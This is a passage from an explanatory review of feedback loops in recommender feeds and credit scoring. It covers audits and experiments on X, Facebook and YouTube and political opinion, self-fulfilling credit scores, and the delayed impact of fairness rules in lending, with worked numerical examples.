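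| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6%* | −1%* | −17% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4%* |

Morosini and colleagues counted a post as polarising if it set social groups against each other in a moral conflict, for instance by blaming or threatening one of them. Toxic posts had the highest amplification, but they were rare to begin with. Their share rose from 3.9 to about 5.4 per cent, while that of polarising posts rose from 14 to about 18.5 per cent. The amplification estimate for toxic posts is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 14 to 70 per cent.

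The ranked feed increased right-leaning posts by nearly the same amount for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. A feed that only matched people's politics would not produce this result, which suggests that X's algorithm generally favoured right-leaning posts at the time. Other effects differed between the groups, with right-leaning accounts seeing fewer left-leaning posts and only left-leaning accounts seeing more toxic posts.

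This last difference fits Epstein's finding that the mismatch is worse for Democrats. But the artificial users never wrote replies, so they can't have trained the algorithm to send them toxic posts by replying angrily. It may have learned from their other actions, such as opening the replies to a post, or from the behaviour of real people with similar interests.

The audit has other limits. All the accounts were new, the month was unusually political, and the researchers told the model to react to at least one post in five. The two feeds also drew on different pools of posts, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of ranking. If a personal feedback loop were gaining strength, the slant would grow as the accounts built up a history, but the main results are averages over the whole period and don't show whether it did.

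Milli's data from real people's feeds also suggest a general tilt towards right-leaning accounts. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the data by account instead of by tweet, after matching each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. Right-leaning accounts reached more people through the ranked feed than through the chronological one, among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The ranked feed was also less divided by party than the chronological feed, and participants' own choices of whom to follow separated them more than the algorithm did. On a scale where 0 means no tendency for people to see the same accounts as others on their own political side, the chronological feed scored 0.15 and the ranked feed 0.06.

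One reason is that the ranked feed showed everyone more of the same few accounts. Musk's account appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and in 179 of the ranked ones. Accounts he had replied to or retweeted also gained reach, as did accounts that posted more agitating tweets (those that stir up conflict). Both factors favoured right-leaning accounts. On average, 30 per cent of their tweets were agitating, compared with 22 per cent for left-leaning accounts and 12 per cent for neutral ones. Musk had also interacted with about twice as many right-leaning accounts as chance would predict.

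When Efstratiou and colleagues allowed for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones, though left-leaning accounts still had a disadvantage. The algorithm may therefore have favoured conflict and closeness to Musk rather than right-wing politics itself, but users still saw more right-leaning posts. The evidence is correlational, and a language model labelled the agitating tweets, with labels that matched a human reader's only moderately well.

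A general tilt can also come from a feedback loop that runs through the whole population. A recommender learns from everybody's reactions, so if one side's posts attract more of them, it may start showing those posts to people on both sides. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. They also report that, across their sample, X promoted tradition, security and obedience to rules most strongly and caring least. If the algorithm applied that order to everyone, it could produce much of the gap between the parties without adapting to anybody's replies.

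### What ranking teaches posters

The simulations of feeds mostly treat the supply of posts as fixed, but posters can see which posts do well and change what they write. The commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, posters learn which ones spread, and what is available for everyone to read gradually changes. Clementson calls this a selection environment. Posters may change their style, and those whose style already fits may gain followers and post more while others lose interest.

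Suppose that 14 per cent of all posts are polarising and that ranking amplifies them by 32 per cent, so they make up 18.5 per cent of what people see. If people who post copy this mix, 18.5 per cent of new posts will be polarising, and ranking will raise their share of the feed to 24.4 per cent. After three rounds of copying, 32 per cent of new posts will be polarising. An audit would measure the same 32 per cent amplification in every round, because the share of polarising posts would rise by the same proportion in the chronological feed used as the baseline. Someone who switched to the chronological feed at the end would still see more than twice as many polarising posts as at the start.

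Real posters would not copy the feed so closely, and audiences might tire of the result, but the example shows why this loop is hard to detect. Experiments that move some users to a chronological feed can also miss it, because both groups read posts from the same writers. Clementson uses this point to explain how mixed results on political opinion could coexist with serious harm to the supply of information. Opinions did not measurably change on Facebook and Instagram, for example, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found some change on X.

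The incentive for posters is fairly well documented. In Efstratiou's analysis, agitating accounts gained reach while news organisations such as the Associated Press and the New York Times lost it. Efstratiou and colleagues note that the platform later let posters earn money, giving them another reason to seek attention. Posters can also read what the algorithm rewards. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that people could use published code to game the system. On 17 August 2026, four days after X released its latest weights, a trade website ran Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), an article on how to work within them.

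Audits make it harder to tell whether people will act on this advice, because they record what appears in a feed and not how people came to write it. A stronger test would follow the same posters before and after a change in the ranking weights. If X gave replies less weight and the posters who depended most on replies became less provocative compared with others, the change in ranking would be a likely cause.

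Some of this learning would happen without any ranking. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that audience feedback to content producers is by far the largest effect on social media, larger than that of the algorithm. A writer whose followers see posts in chronological order still notices which ones they like. Ranking strengthens this feedback by showing successful posts to more readers, and it can distort it when the formula counts an insulting reply as a success.

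## Experiments on whether feeds change political opinion

An audit can show that a feed favours hostile or right-leaning posts, but not whether those posts change anyone's opinions. People with strong views seek out strongly worded posts, so a match between someone's feed and their opinions doesn't show which came first. Randomised experiments avoid this problem. Researchers assign people to different feeds by chance, which makes the groups alike on average, and survey them afterwards. If the groups' opinions differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in feeds is the likely cause.

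Most experiments on feeds have found no measurable change in political opinion. Two experiments on X found different kinds of change, and one of them casts doubt on what the earlier results meant.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let university researchers run experiments on both platforms around the 2020 American presidential election. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could turn down a research question only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not suppress findings. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

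Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some of them had a chronological feed while the others kept the usual algorithm. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, its exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Yet the surveys found no significant difference between the groups in affective polarisation, polarisation over policy issues or political knowledge.

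The chronological feed did little to reduce echo chambers on Facebook. The share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 per cent in the ranked feed to 48.1 per cent in the chronological feed, but the share from politically opposed sources also fell, from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Most of the like-minded content therefore came from the friends, pages and groups that people were already connected to.

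As on X, a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that Facebook's supply of posts suits a ranked feed, because without ranking users get everything from every page and group. In the experiment, the chronological feed did not reduce polarisation within three months, but this doesn't rule out that a better ranking algorithm could.

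In a parallel experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Guess's team removed reshared posts from some people's feeds. These people saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but their polarisation did not change either.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo-chamber theory more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a random half of 23,377 Facebook users. Posts from like-minded sources fell to 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, while the share stayed at 53.7 per cent for the other half. Posts from the other political side replaced about seven of the 17 percentage points lost, and posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced the rest.

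Surveys after the election covered eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None changed measurably. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the data rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the attitudes. Because it measured ideological extremity, this is one of the few large experiments to test directly whether opinions became more extreme. The researchers also found no effects in subgroups such as people with extreme views or unusually one-sided feeds.

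One reason may be that so little of what people see on Facebook is political. The average person in the treated group saw 92 like-minded posts a day, 51 fewer than in the control group. Only 6.9 per cent of the median American user's feed is political. If the same share of the missing posts was political, people in the treated group lost three or four political posts a day from their own side. They also reacted more readily to the like-minded posts they still saw.

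Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded content in people's feeds but, for ethical reasons, did not test the effect of increasing it. The two effects may differ in size, because someone whose feed has already convinced her may not change her mind when the feed becomes more balanced.

### Meta's emergency changes

Meta altered its ranking algorithm while these experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of election fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which affected the ranked feed they used as the comparison. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by around 24 per cent as a share of all news views in a period that began on election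 day.

The dispute mainly concerns misinformation. Guess and colleagues reported 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed had 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed would have had about 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked figure by 24 per cent, it would have been about 78 without them, and normal ranking would have reduced untrustworthy content by only 22 per cent. This calculation probably overcorrects, because the drop that Bagchi found overlapped with only a little over half of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

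Bagchi and colleagues did not reanalyse the surveys of opinion. The emergency changes could still have affected the survey results by making the ranked feed milder than usual, so that leaving it reduced people's exposure to partisan content by less than it normally would. The random assignment remains valid, and the comparison is fair for the feeds people had in late 2020, but the results may not hold for Facebook in an ordinary month. Outsiders can't determine whether they do because Meta has not disclosed the exact timing and effects of most of the changes.

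### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiments all started with people who were used to a ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues also studied people who switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one. They worked without X's cooperation in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between the two feeds. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for an average of seven weeks.

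Before the study, 24 per cent of participants used the chronological feed and 76 per cent the ranked one, so the random assignment created two experiments. About 1,200 users of the chronological feed either kept it or switched to the ranked feed, and about 3,760 users of the ranked feed either kept it or switched to the chronological feed. The table shows the effects of switching, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark effects too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

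| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06* |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04* |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00* |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
| All views on policy and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02* |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00* | 0.00* |

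An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to the right of about 55 per cent of it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined measure runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. On individual questions, 25 per cent of those who switched the algorithm on considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably.

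Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these views. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, since this part of the study had three times as many participants as the other. Of the participants, 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and adjusting for the others hardly changed the estimates.

The direction of the shift matches the content of the ranked feed, which had more conservative content and fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. The ranked feed had no detectable effect on partisanship, and the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

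### How newly followed accounts can keep an effect going

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off to the accounts people follow. Users follow some of the strangers whose posts the ranked feed shows them, so they continue to see those people's posts after they turn the algorithm off.

The data support the first steps of this explanation. Among people who shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who had switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists' accounts, and there was no similar increase for liberal accounts. In the chronological feeds that people would see after the seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 per cent)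 higher for those who had switched the algorithm on.

Suppose that conservative posts make up 10 per cent of a user's chronological feed and 20 per cent of what she sees a few months after she switches the algorithm on. If six of the ten extra percentage points come from accounts she started following in those months, switching the algorithm off reduces the share only to 16 per cent. An experiment that began when she switched it off would measure four points of change instead of ten. It might also find no effect on her opinions, because she has already changed her mind and still reads the activists who persuaded her.

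This allows a second explanation of the Facebook results. Guess's participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment, and the algorithm may already have influenced their opinions and their choice of pages and groups. The lack of a detectable effect after switching it off could mean that it never had any influence, or that three months was too short to undo its influence. Gauthier and colleagues favour the second explanation, but they have no data from Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues offer a little evidence against it. Reducing like-minded content had no more effect on recent members than on people who had joined Facebook years earlier, though even the recent members had used the ranked feed before the study.

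Experiments in which people quit a platform, and so lose both the algorithm and the accounts they follow, are consistent with the second reading. Gauthier and colleagues cite one study in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, quitting Facebook lowered self-reported support for Trump, though the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Quitting also removes friends' posts, groups and advertisements, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of followed accounts.

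Gauthier's experiment leaves part of this explanation untested, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The study therefore did not directly observe whether the new opinions last. It compared two different groups, and the people who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for these traits, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could make this group respond differently. The researchers also did not randomly assign accounts for people to follow, so they could not test whether the new accounts caused the change in opinion.

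Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thinks the X results complement the Facebook ones rather than contradict them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he says that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in that setting happened to be conservative content. The same mechanism might move people to the left on another platform or in another country.

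The follow list is also part of a feedback loop, because the feed changed whom people followed and X uses that list to choose posts for later feeds. Gauthier and colleagues measured only one cycle of this loop, so they can't say whether the effect keeps growing or levels off once people have followed the activists they like.

### Removing and adding hostile posts

The Facebook experiments altered feeds broadly, and most of the posts they moved had little to do with party conflict. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) targeted only hostile posts. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed on X as it loaded. A language model then checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party,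 support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw before the treatment began.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, the researchers ran two experiments side by side. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that fitted the person's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

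The day after the treatment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first). Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

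Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to at least three years of change in affective polarisation in the United States. This comparison indicates only the size of the effects, because the researchers did not check whether they lasted beyond the following day. The emotional effects were shorter still. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but the researchers found no significant differences when they asked again after the treatment.

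Piccardi may have found an effect where the Facebook experiments did not partly because Piccardi's extension removed more hostile content. Guess's chronological feed halved exposure to uncivil posts, but these made up only about 3 per cent of an ordinary Facebook feed, so people saw one or two fewer in every 100 posts. Piccardi's extension removed nearly ten hostile posts from every 100. The "uncivil" and "hostile" categories are not identical, however, and Piccardi excluded people whose feeds were less than 5 per cent political. An expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain similarly concludes that adjusting the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect.

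However, the amount of content can't explain all the results. Adding hostile posts raised their number by only two or three in every 100 posts, yet this changed feelings about as much as removing nearly ten in every 100. Hostile posts from the reader's own side may be especially powerful, or the similar estimates may be due to chance. It is also unclear why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation when people switched to a feed that, according to several audits, favours hostile posts. The two studies took place a year apart, and Gauthier combined affective polarisation with partisanship in a single measure. Piccardi also tested what a feed can do when researchers control the hostile posts in it, while Gauthier tested X's algorithm as the company ran it.

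Accounts also differ on how the treatment affected use of X. The 2024 version of Piccardi's study found no significant change in time spent or likes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on the platform and liked fewer posts.

### Does YouTube lead viewers down a rabbit hole?

In one of the best-known arguments about extremisation, critics say YouTube leads viewers from ordinary political videos to more and more extreme ones. Researchers have studied what YouTube recommends, what people watch and whether the videos change their opinions, but seldom all three together.

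Some researchers study recommendations using bots, automated accounts that watch videos and record what YouTube suggests next. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) reviews several such studies with conflicting results. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 bots and concluded that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their bots the viewing histories of real people. When a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, its recommendations soon became moderate too. This suggests that viewers can quickly escape extreme suggestions by ignoring them, but may continue to receive them if they keep clicking.

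Other audits disagree in a similar way. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes one study of 800 political channels, which found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral content, and another that found filter bubbles, especially for right-leaning users. Liu and colleagues report on a third design, in which real people logged into their own accounts and clicked on recommendations according to fixed instructions. Conservatives got somewhat more conservative suggestions than liberals, but the recommendations leaned slightly to the right for everybody. None of these studies measured whether recommendations changed anyone's opinions.

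Browsing panels, in which volunteers let researchers record the sites they visit, show how people arrive at extreme videos. In one panel, many viewers came through links on other websites, not YouTube's recommendations. In another, few people watched extreme channels, and those who did tended to be subscribers already and were more likely to hold hostile attitudes towards women. These viewers' preferences clearly matter, but the panels can't show whether a recommendation first introduced them to the channel. A subscription may be a lasting result of an earlier recommendation, as with followed accounts on X. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so later panels can't show how earlier versions worked.

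Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations. In the early experiments, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next from four suggestions, watching up to five videos in total. A "slanted" version mostly suggested videos with the same viewpoint as the last one watched, and a "balanced" version suggested equal numbers from both sides. Each choice affected the next suggestions, which created a small feedback loop for each participant.

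The slanted version changed which videos people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before the final survey. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large, immediate effect. In the 2023 version, the researchers wrote that they could not rule out YouTube as a radicalising force, because they had not tested long-term exposure or especially susceptible people.

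### A move to the right is not a move to the extremes

Gauthier's study found a shift in one direction, which does not necessarily move the two camps apart, though the result is sometimes taken as proof that feeds polarise people. If the feed had pushed all users towards their own end of the scale, Democrats would have moved to the left, but they hardly moved.

Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, and views on the investigations into Trump changed mainly among his more loyal supporters. If this pattern is real, the parties moved slightly further apart and some people on the right became more extreme. The researchers caution that their sample was too small to compare such groups reliably. The main results average everyone's opinions on a left-right scale, so they don't show how far individuals moved from the middle.

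Piccardi's study does not show extremisation either. Participants' feelings about the other party changed, but the experiment did not test whether their policy positions became more or less extreme. Affective polarisation is the gap between how people rate their own party and how they rate the other party, and the study measured only the second rating. If people who saw fewer hostile posts felt the same as before about their own party, the gap narrowed by about two degrees.

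Showing people the other side's posts doesn't reliably reduce polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues cite two earlier field experiments that increased exposure to opposing views. Polarisation fell in one and rose in the other, which fits the concern that some people react against what they read. The content of the posts may matter more than which party they come from.

### What a few weeks of data can't reveal

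Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work for Facebook and Twitter, argues that a small effect over several weeks could be part of a large effect over many years. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, he puts the effect on affective polarisation in the Meta experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. He estimates roughly that the total effect of social media is 10 to 20 times larger than experiments like these would measure, because they altered only part of one person's feed for a short time. That would make the total effect at most 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or between about a quarter and a half of the growth. He also says the results are compatible with social media having caused all of the growth.

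He still doubts that social media caused most of the growth in polarisation, which had been rising for 20 years before social media existed. Much of the increase since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar rise. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan content.

A feed's long-term effect on opinion depends heavily on whether small effects persist. Suppose a feed raises affective polarisation by 0.01 standard deviations every three months. Nyhan's experiment could not have reliably detected this, because the smallest effect it could reliably find was 0.019. Its three-month result is therefore compatible with very different long-term outcomes. If none of the effect fades, it adds up to 0.2 standard deviations over five years, but if half of the accumulated effect fades every three months, the total never exceeds 0.02.

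A few people's opinions can also change greatly without moving the average much. If one user in 1,000 moved two standard deviations towards an extreme and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.002 standard deviations. The treated half of Nyhan's sample would have contained about 12 such people, too few to notice in a survey. At the same rate, there would have been 231,000 such people among the 231 million who used Facebook each month in the United States at the time.

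The treatment and control groups also live in the same society and read posts by the same writers, so comparing them can't show whether ranking has made political debate angrier for everybody. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities and compare them with other communities.

None of the experiments tested how retraining a feed's ranking model affects political opinion. Platforms train these models on the reactions of all their users, so a few thousand participants with altered feeds would hardly have affected them. Liu's website used recommendations collected from YouTube in advance, and no model learned from what participants watched. To test retraining, a platform would have to give two large groups separate models. It would regularly retrain one model on its own group's reactions and keep the other frozen, while researchers surveyed the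 same people for a year or more. Netflix used part of this design when it froze its recommender for some subscribers, but it measured what people watched over 60 days, not their opinions.

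## When a credit decision changes the borrower

A lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, so it can misjudge people it has never lent to. A credit decision can also make a mistaken judgment come true, as when a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default. The default then goes into her credit file, where other lenders and later models can use it. Changes in someone's finances usually leave a record like this, whereas researchers who study feeds have to ask people whether their opinions have changed.

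### How a decision reaches the borrower's finances

Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, but approval can help her even before she has repaid anything. Kovrijnykh, Livshits and Zetlin-Jones report in *Building Credit Histories* that when a new borrower opens another credit card, the issuers of her existing cards raise her limits.

A higher interest rate makes default more likely because it raises the payments. On 10,000 euros borrowed over three years, the monthly payment is about 323 euros at 10 per cent a year and 398 euros at 25 per cent. A lender that charges an applicant more because its model rates her as risky therefore increases that risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a bank could correct its forecasts by taking the interest rate into account. The borrower would still face the higher payment.

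An applicant who is refused a loan can lose the income it would have helped her earn, for instance by paying for a van for her business or a training course. She may also turn to a more expensive lender. DeLuca, English and colleagues (2025) found that groups of Americans with lower credit scores had more credit inquiries and used alternative, higher-cost credit more. An inquiry is a lender's check of someone's credit file, and scoring formulas can count it against the applicant. These findings fit the idea that refusals lead people to more expensive loans, but they don't show what would have happened if a cheaper lender had approved them.

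### What a few points can do

People with low credit scores default more often than people with high scores, but this alone doesn't show that low scores cause defaults, because a score is supposed to reflect the borrower's existing financial troubles. To measure the score's own effect, researchers need something that changes the score and nothing else.

*Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) uses a rule about inquiries to measure how a borrower's credit score affects later defaults. People shopping for a loan often apply to several lenders, so the scoring formula counts multiple inquiries within 14 days as one. Two inquiries 13 days apart count as one, while two inquiries 15 days apart count as two, even if the borrowers' credit reports are otherwise identical. As long as people don't time their applications around the cut-off, those just on either side of it should be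 alike on average, and any difference in their later defaults comes from the score. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

An additional inquiry counted in a credit score lowered the score by an average of five points. The extra inquiry did not change the default rate among consumers with clean records, but among those who already had derogatory marks, such as missed payments, the rate rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. This may be because people with damaged records are more often close to a lender's threshold, where five points can determine whether they get a loan or what it costs.

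Duarte and Fonseca estimate that, for consumers with derogatory marks, at least 13 per cent of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. If low scorers in this group defaulted 20 percentage points more often than high scorers, the scores themselves would cause at least 2.6 of those points. Most of the difference could still reflect risks that the scores correctly detected. The estimate comes from people whose inquiries fell about two weeks apart, and others may respond differently.

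In a second study with similar findings, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth used a March 2020 regulatory change that altered credit ratings on an online lending marketplace for reasons unrelated to the borrowers' finances. Default rates changed even though the underlying records had not, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate even if underlying record*.

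### Why a scoring company might not mind

A company that sells credit scores has to convince lenders that the scores work. How it measures success affects whether it wants to avoid defaults that its own scores cause. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company would want to limit these defaults if it aimed for accurate forecasts, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from other borrowers, because the defaults a score causes improve its results on that second measure.

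In a small example, a score divides 200 people into 100 high scorers, of whom 10 will default, and 100 low scorers, of whom 20 will default if the score has no effect on them. The usual measure of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers is the AUC, which Blattner and Nelson used to compare groups. It is 0.60 here, with ties counting as half. If the low score itself causes ten more low scorers to default, because lenders charge them more, the AUC rises to 0.66. The score then appears to separate borrowers better, even though the company has become no better at detecting risk.

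Forecast accuracy, by contrast, gets worse. Even if the company correctly predicts the new default rate of 30 per cent for low scorers, its average squared error for the 200 people rises from 0.125 to 0.15, because an event with a 30 per cent chance is harder to predict than one with a 20 per cent chance. This protection fails if most low scorers were already going to default, because extra defaults would then make the group easier to predict and reduce the squared error.

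### When more credit does harm

Easier credit does not always reduce defaults. *The value of a good credit reputation* studies credit card customers renegotiating their debts with a bank. The bank also offered a clean public repayment record to those who owed more than an arbitrary amount, and the paper compares borrowers on either side of that cut-off. Borrowers were willing to pay the equivalent of 11 per cent of their monthly income for the clean record, which looked better than their finances. Other banks relied on it and lent them more, and the borrowers then defaulted more.

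Both results can be right. A worse score may push a struggling borrower into default by making her existing debts harder to manage, while a better score may lead another to take on debts she can't afford. A lender therefore can't assume that raising everyone's score would start a helpful feedback loop.

Credit-builder loans, small loans whose main purpose is to create a record of regular payments, also have mixed effects. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues randomly encouraged some people to take one out. Average credit scores did not change. The new payments led some people to fall behind on loans they already had, which suggests that they could not manage even a modest extra bill.

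A loan can help a borrower even if it lowers their credit score, so scores alone are an incomplete measure of its effects. Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) studied a bank in Paraguay that used a strict algorithmic cut-off to lend to people it could not assess by traditional methods. Applicants who barely qualified went on to have lower credit scores than those who narrowly missed the cut-off, but some who got loans reported significant economic benefits.

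A feedback loop can also help the borrower without any new loan. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman's *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, in which messages telling people they could view their score reduced late payments and raised scores.

Credit scores also spread further apart as a generation ages. This is weak evidence of a self-fulfilling loop, because lenders may simply learn more about each borrower over time. *Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle* (2026) reproduces the pattern with a simple model based on hidden information.

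### Which extra loans help a group

Many proposals for fair lending require a lender to approve more applicants from a disadvantaged group. Whether this helps the group depends on which applicants get the extra loans. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked this out with a model in which each loan changes the borrower's score once. In their main example, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. For an applicant who repays with probability p,

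expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The result is positive only if p is above two thirds, which is the borrower's break-even probability. If a default costs the lender four times as much as a repaid loan earns, its expected profit is proportional to

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

so it needs an 80 per cent chance of repayment. An applicant between 67 and 80 per cent would gain from a loan on average, but the lender would lose money. Below 67 per cent, both lose on average.

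The table applies these figures to an invented group of 100 people. The lender earns 100 euros on a repaid loan and loses 400 on a default. It lends to applicants in order from safest to riskiest. The last column shows the average change in score across the whole group if the lender stops after that row.

| Chance of repayment | People | Expected change in score per loan | Lender's expected profit per loan | Group's average change in score |
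|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | +52.5 | +50 euros | +5.25 |
| 75% | 20 | +18.75 | −25 euros | +9.0 |
| 60% | 30 | −15 | −100 euros | +4.5 |
| 50% | 40 | −37.5 | −150 euros | −10.5 |

A profit-maximising lender stops after the first ten people, although lending to the next 20 would raise the group's average score further. If the lender approves 60 people, the average still rises, but by less than if it had stopped at ten, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. If it approves everyone, the average falls, which they call active harm. They prove that a profit-maximising lender never causes active harm in this model if its break-even probability is higher than the borrower's.

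No single lending rule is best for every population. A rule requiring equal approval rates, known as demographic parity, can produce any of the outcomes in the table. Suppose the lender approves 60 per cent of the majority. If the disadvantaged group is small, the most profitable way to comply is to leave the majority's rate almost unchanged and raise the smaller group's to nearly 60 per cent, past the point where extra loans help. A milder rule, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. It can also lead to harmful loans, and in some cases the disadvantaged group receives fewer loans under it than from a lender seeking only profit.

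Liu and colleagues tried the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the repayment rates recorded for Black and White borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit-seeking raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered it. Such a lender needs a 91 per cent chance of repayment to break even, and approves so few people that it doesn't make the harmful loans even under equal approval rates. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the researchers chose the gain of 75 points for repaying and the loss of 150 for defaulting.

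The case for a fairness rule is stronger if the lender underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. Its profit-seeking policy then approves too few of them, so a rule that raises approvals is more likely to add loans that help the borrowers. The noisy scores and unlucky records described earlier could cause the lender to make this mistake.

Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping equal rates and aiming for the largest rise in the group's average score, with a limit on how much profit the lender gives up. In the table, that means approving the first 30 people. The 500 euros of profit on the safest ten would exactly cover the expected loss on the other 20. But the lender would have to know how loans affect later scores, and *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that earlier work in this area assumed this was known.

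The model also assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a credit inquiry can lower it, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that even a small drop can matter to people with damaged records. If a refusal lowered the applicant's score by 50 points, a loan would be better for her score whenever 225p − 150 is above −50, which means she has more than about a 44 per cent chance of repaying. All the loans in the table would then be better for the borrower's score than refusals, even though some of them lower it on average.

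### Low expectations that come true

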